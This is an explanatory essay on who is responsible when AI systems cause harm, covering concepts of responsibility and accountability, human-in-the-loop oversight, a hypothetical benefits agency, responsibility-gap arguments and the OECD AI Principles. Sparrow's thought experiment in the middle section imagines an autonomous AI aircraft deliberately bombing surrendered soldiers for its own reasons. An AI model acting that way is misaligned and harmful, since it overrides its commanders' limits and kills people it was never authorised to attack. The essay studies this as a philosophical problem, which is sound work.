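# Who is responsible when an AI system acts: human accountability, meaningful human control and the OECD AI Principles

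## The basic meanings of responsibility, accountability and control

Responsibility for artificial intelligence is the question of who must answer when an AI system harms someone, and on what grounds. Banks, hospitals, armies and public offices let such systems recommend or make decisions, some of which are wrong. When an ordinary tool causes harm, the person who used it or the firm that made it badly must usually answer for it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why AI systems fit this pattern less well. Developers train the systems on data instead of writing full instructions, so even they cannot be sure what a system will do. Users also hand over choices that a person used to make.

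The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, made accountability one of its AI principles in 2019. Philosophers and arms-control diplomats ask for "meaningful human control". Lawmakers require a person to oversee automated decisions, or change the rules on who pays for the damage. These approaches all rely on a few words that people use in several senses. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and finds several common sources of dispute in them.

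### Kinds of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the main senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson's *Responsibility* reprints. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, although he always said that the winter storms were responsible. Storms can be responsible only in the sense of causing something. Doctors found the captain responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

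Causal responsibility means having caused an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her for them. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A single accident can have dozens of causes under this test, which doesn't single out any of them as the cause.

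Someone who is morally responsible for an action can fairly be praised or blamed for it. The scientist is morally responsible if she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually require besides a causal link. The person must have acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and been aware of what they were doing (the knowledge condition). Suppose John presses a button on the wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John injured Mary, but blaming him seems wrong.

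Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If a sign above the button warned that it started the treadmill and John never looked, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him, or at least not fully. Many writers therefore define the knowledge condition by what a person could reasonably have foreseen. They disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some say John must have thought that Mary might break her arm, while others say it is enough that he thought someone might get hurt. This disagreement matters a good deal for AI because the people who build or buy a system often know that it will harm somebody but cannot know whom.

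The philosopher Michael Zimmerman and others take the more radical position that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they did while knowing it was wrong, such as throwing away the manual unread. People rarely do such things in full awareness, so this view could excuse much ordinary carelessness. Critics find it implausible that anyone could escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do, and they seem to be right about that.

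Harry Frankfurt raised a puzzle about the control condition in 1969, when he argued that people can be responsible even if they had no alternative. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* discusses, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. An official who agreed with a decision is in much the same position if their boss would have overruled any refusal.

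Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's duty to keep their children safe. Porter and colleagues give criteria for assigning these duties fairly. A duty should be clear and suit the context. The person must also be able to carry it out with the support they have, and it must not clash with their other duties. They say the role of driver in an automated car fails these criteria because nobody can take over the driving instantly.

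Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences. For example, a minister is accountable when she must answer to parliament for a failed policy. The standard account comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to inform the forum, which can ask questions and then pass judgement. The actor must also face the possibility of consequences, which may be a fine, a forced resignation or only bad publicity. Publishing information is not enough, because a forum may never examine it. Being accountable does not imply guilt, since the forum may approve of what it hears.

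Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment. It often depends on fault. In a common-law negligence case, for example, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. But liability can also arise without moral blame. A delivery company may have to pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if the company itself did nothing wrong.

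### Before the harm and after it

Blame, accountability and liability mostly concern things that have already happened, while role responsibility concerns what someone should do from now on. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the backward-looking kind passive and the forward-looking kind active. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has an active responsibility to test it carefully to prevent harm to patients, and a passive responsibility if a patient is harmed.

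People who mean well can still fail to exercise active responsibility, either because they do not recognize an obligation or because they cannot meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that the product's effects on privacy and well-being are not her concern. They also describe soldiers who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

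The two directions affect each other. Someone who neglected a duty to find out about a danger can hardly plead ignorance afterwards. And as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, if people can regularly escape blame for bad outcomes, they have less reason to take care.

### The people around a system

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys an AI system to find claims that it should no longer be paying. A software company trained the system on the agency's old cases, and the system flags 1,000 claims for suspension every day.

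The software company is the developer. The EU AI Act uses a slightly different term, "provider", which *Article 3* defines as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. An agency that commissioned a system and ran it under its own name would therefore be a provider. In the invented case the agency is only the deployer, the body that uses the system under its authority. The caseworkers at the screens are the operators, although the AI Act uses "operator" for the companies and bodies in the supply chain, including the deployer. The claimants are the affected persons. They did not choose the system and may not know that it exists. They fall outside the OECD's term "AI actor", which covers people and organisations with an active part in a system's lifecycle.

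Each of these labels can cover many people. The developer has engineers, testers and salespeople; the agency has a director, a purchasing office and team managers. Writers on responsibility call the difficulty of dividing responsibility among so many people the problem of many hands, and it is older than AI. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's design was also at fault. Several people were to blame, and it was very hard to determine each person's share.

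### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way to keep people responsible is to keep them involved. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines the common terms. A human *in the loop* takes a direct part in the process, a human *on the loop* oversees a process that runs by itself, and when humans are *out of the loop*, no one takes part. Much of the discussion concerns weapons, where the difference is stark. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, describes an in-the-loop pilot who uses AI to identify a target and then authorises each stage of the attack. A person on the loop would watch and could step in.

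At the benefits agency, a caseworker in the loop must confirm a flag before any payment stops. If caseworkers were on the loop, the system would suspend claims by itself while they watched and reversed suspensions that looked wrong. If they were out of the loop, no caseworker would monitor the suspensions, and the first sign of one would be a payment missing from the claimant's bank account.

These terms describe a person's place in a process but not how much that person can do there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that set-ups with a human in the loop vary a good deal and often fail for reasons outside the human's control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating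 its decisions and being able to intervene.

The agency puts its people in the loop, the strictest of the three arrangements. Its ten caseworkers each work eight hours a day, so they have 4.8 minutes for each of the day's 1,000 flags if they take no breaks. Each caseworker sees an average of 100 flags a day, of which ten are mistakes that look much like the other 90. Someone who confirmed every flag without reading it would therefore be right nine times out of ten. If a proper check took 20 minutes, including a call to the claimant's employer, the ten caseworkers could handle 240 flags a day, and the agency would need 42 people to handle them all.

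The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends realistic time for review and a maximum workload for each shift. The agency has neither, and real agencies have had similar problems. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the power to override it, but the EDPS reports that they were short of time and training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

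### One wrongful suspension

Suppose a claimant changed jobs twice last year. The system flags her claim because it has learned from the old cases that irregular earnings often go with overpayment. A caseworker confirms the flag, the payments stop, and she falls behind on her rent, although she was entitled to every payment. Who is responsible?

Many people are causally responsible for this suspension, because it would not have happened without the developer's software, the agency's purchase and the caseworker's click. Moral responsibility is harder to assign, because everyone involved can offer some defence.

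The caseworker pressed the button, but she had less than five minutes to decide, with a risk score and an ordinary-looking file to go on, and she did not set her own workload. She knew that about ten of her flags that day would be wrong. She can reply that she could not tell which ten, and that spending longer on this file would have left less time for the others. By the criteria of Porter and colleagues, her role was never fair, because no one could carry it out in the time she had.

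Her manager set the workload for the ten people the budget paid for. He never saw the file, and he had told his staff they could reject any flag they doubted.

The agency's director knew the system's error rate when she chose it. She accepted that rate because a person would check every flag before it affected a claimant. She may also point out that caseworkers made mistakes before there was any software.

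The developer delivered a system that is right nine times out of ten, told the agency so, and did not suspend anyone itself. Its engineers never programmed a rule about changing jobs; the system learned that from the agency's records. The developer sold the system on the understanding that trained staff would make the decision.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

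As an excuse, the caseworker cites the workload, her manager cites the caseworker's judgement, and the director and the developer cite a check that hardly took place. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find the same pattern in a crash involving an automated car, where the driver, the manufacturer, its software suppliers and the regulator may each have a legitimate excuse for their part in an avoidable accident. If all the excuses in the agency are valid, the suspension is an example of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which an AI system has caused harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it.

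## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" entered the debate about machines in 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly answer for some of the things that learning machines do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
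2. The people who might have control over a machine are its maker and its operator.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case, and nobody else is either.

According to Matthias, the manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control of it. An operator who knows what the machine will do and switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, it is defective and the maker is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is solely responsible, unless the candle exploded.

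Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. In conventional software, the programmer writes every line and can find and fix every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can read, so the designer can only test it. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, reduces control further, because the machine keeps learning while in use and has to make mistakes to improve. In genetic programming, where programs vary at random and the most successful survive, the designer does not even write the program.

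Matthias gives the example of an office-tower lift that learns when and where people want to travel. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait.

Matthias doubts that a human check would solve the problem. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Nobody would need the system if an expert could check every diagnosis.

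Two of Matthias's footnotes are important to the later debate. In one, he admits that a maker may know how often its machines fail, but he thinks a statistic does not guarantee against a particular error and so does not settle who is responsible for it. In the other, he admits that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a separate point, which many of his critics consider the main one.

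The benefits agency's software fits the argument less well than the lift does. If the software stopped learning before the agency bought it, the developer could test the same system the agency uses and measure how often it is wrong. Premise 3 would then be true of the agency only in the sense that nobody can predict individual mistakes.

### Sparrow's robot war crime

Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known military form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow considers each possible defendant in turn.

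The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can by definition make choices its programmers did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

One could hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer knew the risk and sent the aircraft anyway. Armies already hold an officer who orders an artillery bombardment responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a decision that someone or something else made.

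The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that anything responsible for an act must be a fit target for punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

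Unlike Matthias, Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He reasons that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias does not conclude that using learning machines in general is unethical, since he thinks society cannot do without them.

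Sparrow grants that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts the rule would last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a country that removes the human gains an advantage over one that does not. He also points out that a pilot who fires because an AI display labelled an aircraft hostile depends on a judgement the pilot did not make. The caseworker using a risk score is in a similar position.

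The argument works only if a machine is independent enough that its commander is not responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow says child soldiers are in this position and expects future weapons to be in it too. This is much harder to believe of software that sorts benefit claims, because the software has no aims of its own and does one narrow job that people gave it.

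### Four gaps in one agency

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow and distinguish four responsibility gaps, each of which could occur in the benefits agency.

A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. Matthias described this kind of gap, and the agency has one if everyone's excuse is valid.

A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another. The claimant phones the agency and asks why her payments stopped. The caseworker can tell her that the system gave her a high score but not why, because the caseworker doesn't know that the software has linked job changes to overpayment. This matters even when nobody is accusing anybody, because people normally expect to be able to ask each other such questions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that having to answer them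 makes people more careful.

A public accountability gap exists when public bodies cannot explain themselves to a court, a parliament or citizens. Caseworkers who met claimants in person used to have a lot of discretion. Digital systems have shifted much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose choices the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the American writer Virginia Eubanks, who found that contractors running welfare systems for some US states could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. If a parliamentary committee asked the director of a welfare agency why people with irregular earnings were losing their benefits, she might have to refer the question to a company that treats its model as a trade secret.

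The active responsibility gap comes before any harm. Perhaps the purchasing office compared prices and speed, and nobody thought it was their job to ask how the software would treat people who change jobs. Or perhaps a team manager saw the problem but had no budget to address it. "Gap" has a looser meaning here, because an official who neglected an obvious duty can be blamed, so an active responsibility gap may be the reason there is no culpability gap.

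A remedy for one of the four gaps may leave the others open. A compensation fund could pay the claimant's rent arrears without anyone explaining anything to her. Software that displayed the reasons for each score would help the caseworker answer callers' questions, but she would still have less than five minutes per file. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that blame does not always require an explanation. If the head of a car company puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour, they can be culpable for a crash that nobody can explain.

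### What learning systems add to the problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is mostly one of finding out who did what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares it to stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where the person who dropped the gum is to blame but is long gone. The capsized ferry was a harder case of the same kind. In a true responsibility gap, by contrast, even a perfect investigation would find no one to blame.

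Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the older problem can produce true gaps too, since a bureaucracy can cause harm through many small acts that are each excusable. AI makes this more likely in two ways. It adds people to the chain, such as the other drivers whose data helped train an automated car. Public bodies also pass data to one another, so a citizen may be unable to find out where a mistake about them began.

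The other addition is opacity. On the ferry, investigators could find an open door and ask whose job it was to close it. At the agency, no one wrote down the rule that hurt the claimant. It came from thousands of old decisions that caseworkers made in their ordinary work. An investigator might discover the rule by testing the software and still find no one who did anything wrong in creating it.

But opacity is a poor excuse for an organisation that chose to buy software it could not inspect, as the agency did.

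### Is there a gap at all?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman groups the replies by whether people doubt that the gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or worry about them. The philosopher Daniel Tigard is a doubter. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument from *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility leads back to some human, there is no gap. If it does not, nobody is a proper target for blame, so the demand for someone to blame was a mistake and nothing is missing.

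Tigard can accept all four steps of Matthias's argument, because he disputes the further claim that someone ought to have been responsible. One of Matthias's own examples gives Tigard some support. When a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. If that is acceptable, it is fair to ask why the same loss becomes a moral problem when the vehicle steers itself.

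The reply is less convincing when there is a victim. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow for and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. Tigard would have to show that the intuition is wrong, but in the agency's case it seems sound. The claimant lost her income because an organisation adopted a policy for its own purposes, so it is hard to see her loss as a natural event like a sandstorm.

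Other critics dispute premise 3, the claim that nobody has control. Johannes Himmelreich argues against Sparrow that commanders have the relevant control over autonomous weapons and can be responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm compares machines to human subordinates. A supervisor can be responsible for what her staff do without controlling each of their movements, and Nyholm thinks the same is true of people who supervise and direct machines. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer likewise argue that everyday concepts of responsibility are robust enough to apply to new technology.

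One weakness of the comparison with subordinates is that a human subordinate shares the blame and can explain what happened, while the machine does neither. Some philosophers would therefore reconsider Sparrow's claim that the machine itself cannot be responsible. Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like companies and other group agents, which can bear a kind of responsibility although they feel nothing. That may be coherent, but it would give the claimant little unless a human or a company could pay on the system's behalf.

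*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces much of this disagreement to an older one about "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have towards those who treat them badly or well. Matthias mentions these attitudes in his account of responsibility. On one view, the claimant's resentment is part of what makes someone responsible, so having no one to resent looks like a real loss. On the other, resentment is fair only towards someone who already meets the conditions of control and knowledge, so the claimant may just have to give it up. New facts about AI will not settle which view is right.

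### Responsibility for the decision to use the system

A more promising reply rejects premise 1, that responsibility requires control over the outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car when it hit her, but he is still responsible because he knew that this kind of accident might happen and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows that it may hit someone, so not knowing when or where does not excuse them.

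This directly answers Matthias's footnote about statistics and reverses the lesson Sparrow draws from child soldiers. Sparrow says that no one is responsible when child armies kill civilians, whereas the chapter says that the officer who armed the child is. Most people would surely agree with the chapter.

But both examples make the reply look slightly stronger than it is. Arming a child is wrong even if the child never fires, and driving with a serious risk of seizures is reckless. We already blame these people for their decision, so it is easy to blame them for the result. Someone who used a well-tested system for a good reason has done nothing comparably wrong.

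Zoë Porter (2021) deals with this in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* by splitting the question in two. Porter imagines a good care home that uses robots to help residents stand up, and the robots adapt to each person. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls too hard and injures his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, and nobody was negligent in failing to foresee it.

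Porter argues that the injury is still attributable to the people who delegated the task to the robot, including those who used it on the spot and those who designed and approved it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent in delegating the task, or if the purpose of using the robot did not morally justify the risk to the residents. A careful risk assessment does not by itself excuse them. But a careful team with a purpose that justified the risk would not be to blame, so the injury could be attributable to people who are blameless.

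*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is more cautious, accepting that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether anyone could have foreseen them depends largely on how broadly they are described. Anyone could have predicted that a machine that lifts old people might hurt one of them, even if nobody could have predicted the lawnmower.

The harm at the agency was predictable. The director knew the error rate and what a wrong flag could do to a claimant. Her defence was that people checked the flags, but simple arithmetic would have shown her that her staff could properly check only about a quarter of them. She can be responsible without having controlled the decision in this claimant's case. Unless someone misled her about the staffing or the time a check takes, her excuse fails, and so does the claim that no one is responsible. If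 the developer knew how the agency planned to use the software, its excuse is also weaker.

Many real cases that people call responsibility gaps are probably like this. They look like gaps because people focus on the final decision, where the person at the screen has a good excuse, rather than on the earlier decision to set things up that way.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Sometimes the earlier decision was reasonable too. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be responsible even then. He starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, his attitude would be appalling. The parents can ask him to account for what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only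 say that he did his best and failed.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener can therefore accept that blame requires control and still reject premise 1 for this kind of responsibility.

Applied to AI, his test identifies many people as responsible. In one example, Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in the fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener says that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, since sharing responsibility with others does not reduce anyone's own. The same goes for any testers,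 regulators and managers who contributed. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap others see.

When so many people are answerable, it is impractical to demand answers from all of them, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick a few. One solution is for someone to volunteer. Kiener and David Enoch had both argued earlier that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, and critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable, and that the declaration only gives others permission to turn to that person first.

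He may be making the choice seem harder than it is. Kiener himself suggests that people who contributed more to a harm may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, and that it may be right to approach them first. At the agency, that would mean starting with the director, which would not be arbitrary.

The more serious objection is that an answer may not be enough, because a company could learn to give sincere-sounding explanations after every accident and change nothing. Kiener says that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. This seems too optimistic. Still, Kiener is right that victims often want to hear from the people involved, and that this can happen before anyone has proved fault.

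### Gaps that may be worth having

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, has argued on both sides of the debate. In 2016 he described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone after a robot causes serious harm, but the robot is not a suitable target and its makers and users may not deserve punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, add that this gap may feed the desire for a scapegoat.

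In his 2022 article on tragic choices, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. A choice is tragic if moral obligations conflict so that any decision leaves one of them unmet. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People can deny that such a choice is tragic, make it themselves and live with it, or hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the distress to them, but a machine feels no distress, so handing it to one could spare everybody. This works only if people then accept that no one is responsible for the outcome, because looking for a human to blame would put the burden back on people.

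Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose their own moral skills. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would still reject the argument, because he thinks people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the result. In his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be, much as two sides in a dispute can reasonably leave it to an arbitrator. He also thinks that people feel too much guilt for tragic choices.

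Matthias replied to Danaher in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023). He said that people disagree about hard choices because they have different values, and that an AI system's decision also rests on somebody's values. In his view, the decision looks impartial only because no one can see how it was reached, and he would rather roll dice than leave such choices to AI. This is a strong reply because Danaher wants the machine to weigh the competing obligations. Someone has to decide how it should weigh them, or at least accept how it does, and that person has already made much of the tragic choice.

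Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept some gaps for a different reason. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate similar failures in AI if the technology reduces overall risk, minimizes the risk to each person and fails as rarely as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also don't want engineers to settle that question alone.

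*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* asks what would be lost if there were a responsibility gap. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer can often do that by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do. Both points are true, but a programmer will repair a system only if someone has a reason to ask for the repair, and people who expect to escape blame have less reason to ask.

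None of this helps the agency much. A wrongful suspension is not a tragic choice, because the claimant was entitled to her money and nobody else had a claim to it. The director came closest to a tragic choice earlier, when she herself decided how many people could wrongly lose their benefits to stop overpayments.

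## What the OECD AI Principles say about accountability

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first international standard for AI that governments agreed on. It has five principles for people and organisations that build or use AI and five recommendations for governments. The OECD calls all ten the OECD AI Principles. Principle 1.5 is about accountability. Several of the Recommendation's provisions are relevant to responsibility gaps and meaningful human control, though it uses neither phrase.

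### History and legal force

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times to prepare the basis for a draft. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries originally signed up to it, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed G20 AI Principles based on the Recommendation.

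The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the rest of the text in May 2024. By then, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Saudi Arabia has since joined, and Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* lists it as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD.

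An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding, though the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. Only governments have made this commitment. The Recommendation also "calls on" companies and other AI actors to follow the principles, but the software company that supplied the benefits agency never agreed to do so. The claimant could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that someone had breached principle 1.5.

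Governments can turn the principles into binding rules. In a review for its Council, the OECD (2024) cites Canada, where federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before launching an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The OECD counts 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and concludes that countries are making progress on every principle. But governments reported these initiatives themselves, and a count of policies cannot show whether anyone has been held responsible for a harm.

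### Accountability by role

Under clause 1.5(a), AI actors should answer for whether their systems work properly and whether they have followed the other four principles. AI actors are the organisations and individuals that play a part in an AI system's lifecycle, which runs from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to operation and retirement. At the benefits agency, the term covers the developer, the agency itself, the director who chose the software and each of the ten caseworkers.

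The mention of the other principles matters because a system can work exactly as its maker promised and still treat people badly. The agency's software is right nine times out of ten, as the developer said it would be. But under principle 1.3, AI actors should give people who are worse off because of an output the information they need to challenge it. The caseworker could not tell the claimant why the system had flagged her, and the agency has to answer for that even if the software has no fault.

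What an actor has to do depends on its role, the context and the state of the art. The Recommendation does not define these terms, but their general meaning is fairly clear. A developer answers for how it trained and tested a system, while a caseworker who uses it can hardly answer for the training data. A system that can stop someone's income calls for more care than one that suggests films. No actor has to do what is technically impossible.

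### Records and risk management

Under clause 1.5(b), AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's lifecycle, so that people can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. The developer would therefore record which old cases it used for training, and the agency would record every flag and what the caseworker did with it.

Such records could reveal the agency's problem before any claimant complained. About 100 of the 1,000 daily flags are wrong. If the log showed that caseworkers rejected only five flags a day, the director would know that at least 95 people a day were wrongly losing their payments.

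Clause 1.5(b) does not identify who is entitled to inquire, so it lacks the definite forum that Bovens's account requires. "Inquiry" could mean a court's questions or the claimant's phone call, but a company could also read it to mean little more than its own internal audits.

Under clause 1.5(c), AI actors should manage risks systematically in each phase of the lifecycle "on an ongoing basis". They should also cooperate where appropriate with suppliers, users and others, and adopt responsible business conduct, the OECD's term for its expectation that companies prevent and address harm connected with their activities. The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance explains what this involves, and companies can describe their practices under the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process.

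The word "ongoing" matters for systems that keep learning, such as Matthias's lift. Testing the lift before selling it is not enough. The manufacturer cannot predict any one long wait, but it can monitor waiting times and change the software if some become too long.

This clause also limits the duty according to an actor's "ability to act", a phrase missing from 1.5(a). The phrase resembles Porter and colleagues' criterion that a person must be able to carry out a duty. The caseworkers cannot hire the 32 extra colleagues they would need to check every flag properly, but the director can ask for the money or have the system send fewer flags.

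### Oversight and the power to stop a system

Provision 1.2(b) is the closest to meaningful human control. Under it, AI actors should have safeguards for human rights and democratic values, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". These safeguards should also address the risk that someone misuses a system or uses it for an unintended purpose. The words "such as" make human oversight only an example of a safeguard. The clause does not require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum for the time or knowledge an overseer should have.

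The agency could therefore point to its caseworkers and claim to have the capacity for oversight, although they have time to check only about a quarter of the flags properly. The best answer is that safeguards should also be appropriate to the context, and a check that caseworkers usually don't have time to do properly is hardly appropriate when someone's income depends on it.

Under clause 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely take out of service an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. The OECD added this in 2024. Its review links the idea to discussions at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about humans losing control of AI.

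The clause is just as relevant to more ordinary systems. The agency's director needs a way to switch off the software and return to the old procedure without interrupting everyone's payments. But 1.4(b) does not specify who should create the mechanism or decide when to use it. A developer could supply a stop button, and the agency could put nobody in charge of pressing it. Under 1.5(a), some AI actor would have to answer for this, but the developer and the agency could easily disagree about which one.

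### From the 2019 text to the 2024 text

In 2019 the accountability principle was a single sentence, almost identical to the current principle 1.5(a). Traceability and risk management came under principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | 1.5: accountability by role, context and state of the art | 1.5(a): the same |
| Traceability | 1.4(b): to allow analysis of a system's "outcomes" | 1.5(b): to allow analysis of its "outputs" |
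| Risk management | 1.4(c): risks such as privacy, digital security, safety and bias | 1.5(c): adds responsible business conduct, cooperation, and labour and intellectual property rights; "bias" becomes "harmful bias" |
| Human involvement | 1.2: "capacity for human determination" | 1.2(b): "capacity for human agency and oversight", with misuse as a further risk |
| Override, repair and retirement | No provision | 1.4(b) |

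The OECD's review explains the move by noting that traceability and risk management apply to all the principles and all phases of the lifecycle. The move also changes what the records are for. Both versions of the traceability clause begin with "to this end", which referred to making systems safe in 2019 and now refers to making people accountable. Records that help an engineer repair a fault may be of little use to an auditor who wants to know who approved the system.

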